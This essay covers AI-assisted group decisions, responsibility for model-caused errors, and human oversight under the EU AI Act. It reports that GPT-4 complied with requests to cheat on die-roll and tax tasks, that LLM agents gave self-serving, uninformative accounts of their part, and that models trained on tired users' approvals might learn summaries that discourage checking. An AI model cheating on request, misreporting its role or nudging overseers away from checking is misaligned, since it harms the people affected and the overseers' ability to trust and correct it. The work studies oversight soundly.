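In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether groups catch mistakes that one person would miss. They asked 92 groups and 93 individuals to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm that several US states have used. Groups discussed each case in a chat and had to agree on an answer.

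Groups matched 68 percent of the algorithm's wrong predictions, compared with 53 percent for individuals. They rejected 24 percent of its correct predictions, compared with 37 percent for individuals. These effects largely offset each other. Groups were accurate 58 percent of the time and individuals 55 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The one clear benefit of discussion was a smaller racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while the gap for groups was 2 points.

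In the chat logs, some groups started with the algorithm's prediction, and others used it to settle a disagreement. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

Breaking ties in the algorithm's favor could explain most of the difference between groups and individuals. Dropouts left 43 of the groups with only two members. If each member would have answered as the individuals did, groups of three followed their majority, and pairs followed the algorithm whenever they disagreed, groups would have matched 65 percent of the wrong predictions and rejected 23 percent of the right ones, close to the actual 68 and 24. This rough calculation treats members' answers as independent and all cases as equally hard, so it doesn't prove that the groups behaved this way. But a committee can easily avoid the risk by agreeing in advance to break ties without the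 model.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found that teams were less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer for wrong advice. They gave 46 students 19 logic puzzles to solve, either alone or in teams of four, with advice from a simulated chatbot. Teams got 75 to 79 percent of their final answers right, compared with 69 percent for individuals.

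| | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting reoffending | Logic puzzles |
| Advice | A real algorithm, right on 57% of the cases used | Scripted answers, right on 68% of the puzzles, including the first nine |
| When people saw the advice | With the case, before they had formed a view | After writing down private answers |
| Sample | 92 groups and 93 individuals | 6 teams and 22 individuals |
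| Measure of over-reliance | Final answer matches wrong advice | Right first answer dropped for wrong advice |
| Groups, compared with individuals | Relied more | Relied less |

The larger experiment deserves more weight, but everybody in it saw the model's answer before thinking about the case, as happens in a badly run committee. Writing down private answers may have protected the students. The puzzles may also have helped, because someone who has solved a puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, whereas nobody can show that a defendant will reoffend. Neither experiment compared groups that wrote down private answers with groups that didn't, so we don't know how much that step helps.

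Committee members may also behave differently from participants in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. Most of the nine used crowd workers, who are paid small sums per task, or experts working on unfamiliar tasks. When experts did something close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. But expertise doesn't fully protect against it. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors who saw only the AI's answer were wrong on 66 percent of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5 percent for crowd workers.

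### When several advisers agree

If the city buys a panel of models, each member may see several verdicts at once. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested the effect on 348 people, who worked alone. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. For each one, they answered, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again.

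Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. On income, for example, it was 73.7 percent with three and 70.6 percent with one. Five advisers were no better than three. Giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

Agreement among the advisers mattered more. The table shows the results for cases where a person had three advisers and first gave a different answer from the majority of them.

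| Task | Gave up a right answer: advisers unanimous | Gave up a right answer: one adviser dissented | Kept a wrong answer: advisers unanimous | Kept a wrong answer: one adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 10% | 54% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 46% | 69% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 41% | 63% |

One dissenting adviser roughly halved over-reliance, but it also made people much more likely to ignore a majority that was right. With five advisers, a three-to-two split lowered people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

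The advisers were decision trees, not language models. A decision tree is a simple program that reaches a prediction through a series of tests, and GPT-4o only put the trees' reasons into words. Each tree was right on 70 percent of the cases. Tsuchiya and Baba also didn't choose when the trees would disagree, so the divided cases may have differed from the unanimous ones in other ways. Still, the result is a warning, because models that share their errors can agree on a wrong answer, and people find a unanimous verdict the hardest to resist.

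A second opinion has a similar effect. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge, with an AI's help, whether film reviews were positive or negative. When people always saw a second opinion as well, they followed wrong advice less often and rejected right advice more often, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. It made no difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI. When people could choose whether to request a second opinion, those who did relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI.

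Many remedies for over-reliance make people more or less willing to follow advice in general, without helping them recognise which advice is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting an AI's advice and its reasons, and found this pattern in all of them. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 percent of trials, and the advice was right in about two-thirds of those cases. A city that wants its members to be more sceptical should therefore count the good advice they reject as well as the bad advice they accept.

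### What people say aloud and what they write

Advice can also influence moral choices. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answers. Others heard those answers from a synthetic voice presented as an AI, either without explanation or with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. A control group heard no one else's answers. On most dilemmas, the scripted answer was one that people usually reject.

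Venerina and colleagues report that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and more than the AI that gave none. The size of this effect is hard to judge because the paper describes its measure of conformity inconsistently. It treats people as conforming when their answers are close to a set of reference answers, but takes those reference answers from the control group, whose choices the scripted answers were meant to contradict.

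Participants said each answer aloud and then wrote one on a private form. In the video call, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones. With the AI, the figure was 2.6 percent when it gave reasons and 0.8 percent when it didn't. Many people evidently went along with the human majority in public while privately disagreeing.

The researchers conclude that the AI's reasons really changed people's minds. They may be right, but they didn't record what each person thought before hearing the AI. The lesson for committees is that a show of hands can greatly overstate agreement. A written ballot reduces pressure from colleagues, but it can't undo a model's influence on someone it has persuaded.

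### A devil's advocate against the model's advice

A second model can argue against the first one's advice. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tried this with 350 people in 120 small groups. The task was again to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Each person made a private prediction, saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case and then answered again. The majority of the final answers became the group's prediction.

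The researchers had deliberately trained the AI on data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences. In the cases they used, it was correct for 37.5 percent of these defendants and 62.5 percent of the others.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate against either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority view. In one version, it posted three short criticisms at the start. In the other, it joined the discussion. For each new message, a program first asked GPT-3.5 whether the message analysed the case, then whether it supported the view being challenged. GPT-3.5 replied only if both answers were yes.

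Only one of the four devil's advocate arrangements, in which the model joined the discussion and challenged the AI, had groups that were significantly more accurate than those without a devil's advocate. Their accuracy was higher by 0.135 standard deviations, or about 7 percentage points on a case that half the groups get right. This result could easily be chance, because it only just passed the usual 5 percent test (p = 0.047) and was one of 12 comparisons. The gain came mainly from ordinary cases, not from the defendants the AI judged worst, and none of the arrangements significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions. Challenging the group's majority had no significant effect.

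The more accurate groups also had a worse experience. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. The model sometimes repeated itself, and some participants decided to ignore it. Lee and colleagues suggest that moderate criticism improves a group's thinking but that too much overloads people and makes them less willing to use the tool.

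GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would probably argue better. But a devil's advocate opposes good advice as well as bad, so a more persuasive one could do more harm when the advice is right. It would be more useful if it had information about where the advice was likely to fail. Chiang and colleagues propose giving it details of the data used to train the AI adviser. The city could also give it the adviser's record on past applications and instruct it to object only when it can cite a passage in the current application.

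### An order of work

These findings suggest a sequence in which the city panel's members could write down their judgements privately, discuss them, see the model's advice, and then take a final vote and give their reasons. None of the experiments tested the whole sequence. It suits questions of preference, and questions of fact on which the model hasn't been clearly more accurate than the members. When the model has been clearly more accurate, the sequence may lead to worse answers by encouraging members to defend their own, and the tie-breaking procedure that Berger and colleagues propose is a better choice.

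The panel can't measure reliance without the private judgements, which also give members something to compare with the advice. Members should also record how confident they are. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt an AI's different one, though the analysis covered only 27 people. If a member often drops confident answers, it is therefore worth asking why. The main drawback of the sequence is the time it takes, so the panel may want to keep it for applications that remain in doubt after simpler checks. People may also become attached to an answer once they have written it down.

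Discussing the question before seeing the model's advice is the step least certain to help. It keeps the model's answer from becoming the starting point, as happened in some of the COMPAS groups. Natali and colleagues compared the two orders. Some teams discussed each puzzle for a minute, gave an answer and then had a minute to consider the advice. Others saw the advice first and had two minutes to discuss it. Teams that talked first were less likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice, but more likely to keep a wrong answer when the advice was right. Their final answers were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the other teams.

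With so few teams, that gap could easily be due to chance, and the teams that talked first had less time to weigh the advice. Natali and colleagues suspect that talking first made teams settle on a view and dismiss the AI. The city panel can reduce this risk by not voting aloud before the advice arrives and leaving enough time to discuss it. Members should also write down a second private answer at the end of the first discussion, so that the panel can tell whether the discussion or the model changed their minds.

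When the advice arrives, members should see how each model voted and what any dissenting model objected to. The evidence on dissent supports showing them this, although they will also reject more good advice. One member should also check the advice against the application before anyone changes an answer. This check is worth the time, because the pathology experts relied more on the AI when they had to hurry.

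Members should cast their final votes in writing and at the same time. The gap between spoken and written answers in the video calls strongly supports this. Each member should also give a reason that refers to something in the application. The evidence for this is indirect. People's reliance on automation seems to depend partly on whether they have to account for their decisions. Giving a reason takes a few minutes per case, and a member can still invent one for an answer that came from the model.

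| Step | What to keep | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Private judgement | Answer, confidence and time of entry | Members enter answers after the advice has gone out, or use the model's wording |
| Discussion | Each member's second private answer | Everyone moves to one answer and nobody can name the fact that persuaded them |
| Advice | Each model's vote, and which documents members opened | Members change answers without opening the application, or always move their scores halfway to the model's |
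| Final vote | Written answer and reason | Reasons mention only the model, or tied votes always go its way |

These signs don't prove over-reliance, since a member may change an answer quickly after the model points out an obvious mistake. The panel should reread a few cases where members changed their answers and a few where they kept them against the advice, and enter those with known answers in the table of 100 cases. If nobody has changed an answer all year, the members may have been right every time, or they may have stopped reading the advice.

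## Saying who answers for the decision

Written votes and reasons show what each member of the city panel did with the model's advice, but they don't settle who has to answer for a bad decision. "Responsible" can mean that a person caused an outcome, deserves blame for it, or owes an explanation and a remedy to the people it affected.

A clerk who posts a mistaken refusal letter helps cause the refusal but has done nothing wrong. Blame requires a fault, such as approving a reason that nobody had checked. The city may owe the applicant a correction even if every official took reasonable care.

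### Many hands

Groups blurred these distinctions long before they used models. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson argued against simply blaming the person at the top or the group as a whole, and for asking whether each person helped cause the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

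Voting makes it harder to say who caused a decision. If all five members approve a list, it would still have passed had any one of them voted against it, so each can claim to have made no difference. If that excuse worked for one member, it would work for all five, and nobody would have caused the decision. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, avoids this result by counting an act as a cause if it would have been needed in the absence of other sufficient causes. If any two of the five votes are set aside, each of the remaining three is needed for a majority, so all five votes count as causes.

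Ignorance is also a limited excuse. Thompson argues that an executive is responsible for a subordinate's mistake if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even without foreseeing that particular one. Describing the outcome precisely also makes it easier to identify who is responsible. Perhaps no single person is responsible for "an unfair funding round", but somebody decided that members would read only the top 80 applications.

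Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody involved is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for a grants decision made with a model will usually be fragmented. One person chooses the supplier, another writes the instructions and five others vote.

When a group uses a model, the model's developers and vendor also shape the result, and nobody in the group carried out the model's step. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that responsibility is even harder to assign with several agents, because human organisations at least have a chain of command. An agent that coordinates others has little access to their reasoning, and each of the others lacks the wider context. The question of who was in charge inside such a system may therefore have no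 useful answer.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a harm occurs and nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines create such gaps. In one example, a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings while in use.

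Applied to the city panel, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. No member controls or can foresee what the model will produce.
3. Therefore, no member is responsible for a wrong refusal that results from the model's output.

**Control and foresight.** The first premise is plausible, but a lot depends on how much foresight it demands. Matthias wants more than statistics. On this view, knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't help assign responsibility, because it doesn't guarantee against errors. Thompson's standard is lower and fits ordinary judgement better. A landlord who ignores a faulty boiler can't predict which tenant it will harm, but is still to blame. Likewise, a panel that knows its model wrongly rejects one eligible applicant in twenty can't excuse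 itself by saying it didn't know which ones.

The panel controls whether the model's ranking determines any decision, even though nobody can tell from a neural network's parameters how it will judge a new application. Matthias's examples are mostly machines that keep learning in use, or that work where no expert can check them, such as a cancer-detection system in a remote area. By contrast, a language model doesn't normally change its parameters between applications, and the five panel members can read the applications themselves.

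**The choice to delegate.** Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Choosing to use a model is itself an act, and the people who choose can find out how often it fails, what it can't read and whether applicants can appeal. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers, but calls it "a different point" and adds that there may be no safe alternative. For a grants panel, this point matters most because a safer alternative often exists, though it may be slower.

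This reply has limits. A volunteer who joined after the city bought the system didn't choose it, and answers only for how they used it. And if the city tested the model well, members checked a sample of its refusals, and a mistake still got through, perhaps nobody deserves blame. That is a real gap in blame, but the applicant can still get an explanation and a remedy. Matthias points out that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes and insurance. The city can do the same for its applicants.

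### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite danger is that somebody with little control takes all the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of its human operator.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then made errors that led to a crash that killed all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports still focused on the pilots. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although software does much of the flying.

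After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who may have been looking down. Investigators found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own safety features, which might have braked in time, had been switched off.

Elish selected a few famous accidents and studied mainly how the press and official reports described them, so these cases don't show how often operators are blamed for a machine's failure. In one counterexample, the manufacturer got the blame after a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine's operators had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public.

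On a committee, the person likely to be blamed for a model's mistakes is the member assigned to review its work. A member who has to confirm 200 rankings in a four-hour session has 72 seconds for each. If one turns out to be wrong, the file will show that member's signature next to it. The member deserves the blame only if they had the time, information and authority to change the result. Otherwise, the fault lies with whoever designed the review.

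### Vague instructions

People may also use a model to keep their distance from something they would not do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. In the basic task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it. The researchers varied how people instructed the program.

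| How the rolls were reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95% |
| The participant wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| The participant chose the data for training the program | about 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The pattern was almost the same in a study of 597 people and in another of 801 who could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues attribute it to deniability. A person who turns a dial towards profit leaves the method of cheating to the program, without plainly ordering a lie such as "if the die shows 1, report 6".

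The figures somewhat exaggerate the difference because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. People turning it at random would have looked honest 14 percent of the time. But people did not choose at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, when chance would predict one in six. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of counting honest people.

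When people gave instructions in ordinary language, about 25 percent of requests asked for some cheating, whether the agent was a language model or a person. But when told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time and people 42 percent, even though people lost money by refusing. In a second task, which involved under-reporting income for tax, the figures were 61 and 26 percent. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on the specific form of cheating, added at the end of the user's instructions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

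The participants were individuals with a few cents at stake, but a panel could easily create the same distance. If the chair asks a model to "rank the applications by how much credit they will bring the city", the model may favour well-known charities even though no member wrote "prefer well-known charities". The person who wrote the instruction answers for that preference if they could have foreseen it. The panel should therefore give the model explicit criteria and keep a record of the exact wording.

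### What agents report about their own part

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, give a reason not to rely on a model's own account of who was responsible for a decision. They paired up 800 agents running on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to play a game that 764 people had already played. Each player chose one of nine locations, and the more rewarding locations carried a higher risk of capture by a predator. The pair ended up halfway between their two choices and shared the gains and losses equally. After each round, both players divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner.

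People and agents both moved towards their partners' choices, and both claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. People who gave more weight to their partner's results showed less of this bias (a correlation of −0.25). Among agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it fell to −0.04, not significantly different from zero, once the researchers adjusted for how far apart the partners' choices were. The agents' statements about responsibility therefore revealed almost nothing about how much they had taken their partner into account.

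A correlation of −0.25 is weak too, so people's accounts of their own part aren't a reliable guide either. The study also covered only one old model and only pairs of agents. But Okada and colleagues sensibly warn against basing oversight on such reports. If a ranking agent's report to the panel includes the claim that it "weighed every criterion equally", the chair should check the scores for evidence.

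### What the law expects of company directors

Many company directors already use models for board work, and they are a useful legal test because statutes specify whose work they may rely on. In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, § 141 of the state code, *Board of directors*, requires every director to be a natural person. It protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on anyone else they reasonably believe to be an expert in the matter, if the company selected that person with reasonable care.

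Section 76 of South Africa's *Companies Act, 2008*, published by Acts Online, has a similar list of those directors may rely on: employees they reasonably believe to be competent; lawyers, accountants and other professionals the company retains; and board committees. Neither list mentions software. Mondaq explains that in Delaware a model isn't a "person", so a board has to rely on the people who use the model and check its work.

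Directors may still read a model's recommendation, agree with it and vote for it, but they can't safely offer it as a substitute for their own decision. This matters most for the business judgement rule, which stops courts from second-guessing honest business decisions that turn out badly.

In Delaware the rule is a presumption in the directors' favour. According to the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, it applies if most of the directors have no conflict of interest and they act in good faith and with due care. The guide says that directors should review information critically and "not accept it blindly", but courts usually intervene only for gross negligence. South Africa sets its conditions by statute. A director must have taken reasonably diligent steps to become informed, must have no undisclosed personal financial interest, and must have believed, with a rational basis, that the decision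 was in the company's best interests.

Suppose a model ranks three companies that a board might buy. A director who reads the reports behind the ranking, questions the finance chief and then votes for the model's first choice should keep the rule's protection, even if the purchase fails. If the director instead votes for that company without reading anything, she has probably not taken diligent steps under the South African act, and a Delaware court might find her grossly negligent. She might still owe no damages in Delaware, because a company's charter can exempt directors from paying them for carelessness, though not for disloyalty.

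Courts have decided few cases about who answers for a decision made with AI. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reports no final Delaware decision that applies directors' duty to monitor their company to failures in governing AI. Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, describes two Australian judgments. In a case against directors of the casino company Star Entertainment, the court accepted that directors use AI to get through board papers, but criticised relying privately on summaries without an agreed policy. In the other, two shareholders asked ChatGPT instead of a lawyer how to remove a third. ChatGPT cited a clause that wasn't in the company's constitution, and the court found the two had treated the third oppressively. Neely concedes that neither judgment makes a board liable merely for using a summary tool.

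Some academics want stricter rules. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) argues for a heightened duty to be informed. *Directors 'should be liable' for AI boardroom use* (Hinks, 2026) reports a proposal by two Italian professors to hold directors liable if they can't show that they understood and documented the model's role. Such a rule would discourage boards from approving recommendations without reading them, though it might also encourage them to produce paperwork for its own sake.

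Boards are commonly advised to have a human expert check the model's output before it reaches them. Davison (2026), also titled *AI in the boardroom*, quotes a South African forensics manager who recommends this. The practice fits the statutes well, but it can create a moral crumple zone if the expert only has time to sign.

### A wrongly refused kitchen

The same questions apply to the city panel as to a company board: who made the judgement, what they knew and whose work they were entitled to trust. But public bodies answer under different rules, which for some uses in Europe include the EU AI Act's oversight duties.

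Suppose the model ranks the community kitchen 143rd out of 200. The software couldn't read the kitchen's scanned budget, so the model treated it as missing. The fund can pay for 60 projects, and the chair has told members to read only the top 80. All five members approve the list, and the city's letter gives "no budget supplied" as the reason for refusal. When the kitchen complains, a clerk opens the file and finds a complete budget.

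The city first has to establish whether the mistake lost the kitchen a grant. If members reassess the application and place it 38th, it probably did. If they place it 95th, the kitchen would have missed out anyway, and the city owes it a corrected explanation but no money. The software will have made the same mistake with other scanned budgets, so the city should also look for affected applicants who didn't complain.

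| | What they did | What they answer for | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Told members to stop at the top 80 | Whether that was reasonable, given the model's known errors | The instructions to the model, its test results, and the reason for the cut-off |
| Members | Approved the list | Their own votes, and any warning they saw and ignored | Which files each member opened, and each member's vote and reasons |
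| City | Bought the system and set the timetable | The explanation, the fresh review and the remedy, whoever is at fault | The contract, the time allowed for review, the refusal letter and the complaint |
| Vendor | Supplied the model and its document reader | Whether the system worked as described, and whether the vendor disclosed known faults | The manual, the software version, the log for this file and earlier complaints |

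All four helped cause the refusal. Who deserves blame depends on details found only in the record. If the manual warned that the software skips scanned pages and the chair had read it, the chair is mainly at fault for not adding a check. If the vendor knew about the problem from other customers and kept quiet, the vendor deserves most of the blame. If the list showed "budget unreadable" beside the kitchen's name and the members approved it anyway, they share the blame. If the vendor and the city had both tested scanned pages carefully without finding the fault, there may be nobody to blame.

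In each version, the city owes the kitchen the true reason for its decision, a new assessment by people who have read the application, and the grant if it earned one. The city can recover the cost from the vendor if the contract allows, but the kitchen shouldn't have to wait for that. Volunteers who acted in good faith shouldn't have to pay, because the city chose the system and, unlike them, can spread the cost.

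People may hesitate to keep such a record because others can use it against them. The law firm Akerman describes board records as both the main weapon of people who sue a company and the company's main shield. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026) reports that a Delaware court treated a chief executive's ChatGPT sessions as evidence that the stated grounds for firing a subsidiary's executives were a pretext. But without a record, a member who read the kitchen's file can't prove it, and may share the blame with members who didn't read it. Entries made before the complaint are the most convincing, because nobody yet knew which decision they would have to defend.

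When the city reviews the mistake, it may want to report a "system error" without naming anyone. Thompson criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for a similar choice, and recommends separating individual faults from faults in the process. Thompson would appoint an overseer for the process in advance, who would be accountable for finding weaknesses and either correcting them or recommending corrections. The overseer needs to be independent and to know the system well, and these requirements can conflict. The employee who runs the city's software knows it best, but may have recommended buying it. The city could instead appoint someone from another department and give them access to the logs, the vendor and the complaints.

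## Setting up oversight that can change the outcome

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct and stop what a model does in a decision. Its main purpose is to prevent harm. An overseer who can see every log and complaint may still achieve nothing if the city has already paid out the money or the panel can ignore the overseer's findings. To judge an arrangement, a city can suppose that the model is wrong and ask who would notice, how soon, and what they could still change.

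### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option". They need epistemic access, which means enough knowledge to recognise a risk and what would avert it. They need self-control, which even a diligent person loses when exhausted or when the work is too dull to hold their attention. And they need fitting intentions, because somebody who doesn't want to find errors will let them through.

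The members who refused the community kitchen had causal power, since any three of them could have voted down the list. But they lacked epistemic access if nothing on the list showed that the software had failed to read the budget. On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the risks they oversee. A reviewer who doesn't meet all three is in the moral crumple zone that Elish describes, and may take the blame for errors they had no real chance to prevent.

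Sterz and colleagues list time pressure, exhaustion and conflicting roles as working conditions that can undermine oversight. A manager, for example, may have to invite only the best candidates to interview while also checking the hiring software for unfairness. People pay more attention when they have to explain their decisions, but if they must file a report only when they override the model, they may stop overriding it. The city panel can avoid this by asking members for a reason whether they accept or reject the recommendation.

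The conditions come from conceptual analysis, not experiments, and they don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough. They are most useful for finding what is missing from a proposed oversight arrangement.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

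- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

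The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 covers understanding a system's output but doesn't mention its input. In the kitchen's case, the output was easy to interpret, but the fault was in a scanned page that never reached the model. They also expect that courts will have to decide what "effective" means in particular cases, because Article 14 mixes very specific requirements, such as the stop button, with very vague ones.

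Most group decisions fall outside the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes agents that screen CVs and rank candidates as high-risk, along with those that assess people's creditworthiness. The annex also covers admission to schools and universities, individuals' eligibility for essential public benefits, and tools that help judges research and apply the law. A hiring committee or an admissions panel would therefore often be using a high-risk system. A company board choosing an acquisition probably wouldn't be, nor would the city panel when it funds organisations.

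The duties for Annex III systems don't apply yet. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes how the European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026, and argues that they only gave the EU more time. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendments postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the oversight requirements. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026.

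European data-protection law already restricts significant decisions about individuals that rely solely on automated processing. Official guidance says that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", so a hiring committee that approves a model's ranking without reading it can't safely wait until 2027 to improve its oversight.

### The objection that oversight rules give false comfort

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and similar texts. Some ban fully automated decisions, some let a person override the algorithm, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can provide the oversight they call for, although most research suggests people can't.

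An organisation can easily satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. The power to override helps only if people use it well. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. Police in London who checked facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. Explanations meant to make oversight meaningful can make people trust wrong answers more.

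Green's second criticism is that these rules make bad systems easier to defend. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the technology's three suppliers blamed its users. Yet by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Because the rules required a human check, the people who had chosen the system could blame those who had to use it.

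Oversight rules can also contradict themselves. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, the risk-scoring algorithm, provided that the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to consult one that may never change a decision. A panel that defends its model by insisting that the model "only advises" has the same problem.

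Green wants institutions to justify a system before they use it. An agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the algorithm is. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, and run experiments to test whether people can oversee it. Ordinary volunteers could take part in the early experiments, and the staff who would use the system in later ones. The agency would publish its case, and an elected body or the public would have to approve it. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar process for surveillance technology, in which the city council decides after a public meeting.

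Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on oversight is mixed, and that it would be a mistake to dismiss oversight before working out what makes it effective. In one case that Green also cites, child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of a screening tool's errors. The tie-breaking procedure that Berger and colleagues tested also suggests that results depend on how people and models work together. The evidence Green reviews predates today's language models and comes mostly from risk scores and laboratory tasks.

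These replies weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they don't affect the proposal. Green allows human oversight that has passed a test, and puts the burden of proof on the institution that wants to rely on it. For a small grants fund, a few pages and one experiment on past applications might be enough. An elected council could still approve a bad system, but it would be harder to blame the reviewer for that choice.

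### When the work wears down the overseer

A reviewer who passes a test in January may be less reliable by June. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. After many routine approvals, people stop looking closely. They also get less practice at the task itself, so they are least able to step in when the agent fails at something difficult.

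Training may make the decline worse. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the model may learn to write summaries that discourage checking. A city should therefore ask its supplier whether members' approvals become training data.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies. One is deliberate friction, which makes people think before they approve. A member might have to record a view before seeing the advice, or answer "what evidence would change your mind?" Another is rotating people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. A third is regular practice without AI, which maintains their own skills. On the city panel, each member could judge ten applications per round without AI, and a different member could lead the checking each time.

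They also answer three objections. People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for them to authorise. Better explanations and logs would help, but only if people have the attention and knowledge to use them. Better-aligned models might one day make oversight unnecessary, but that is an assumption, and training models on people's preferences depends on people's judgement staying sound.

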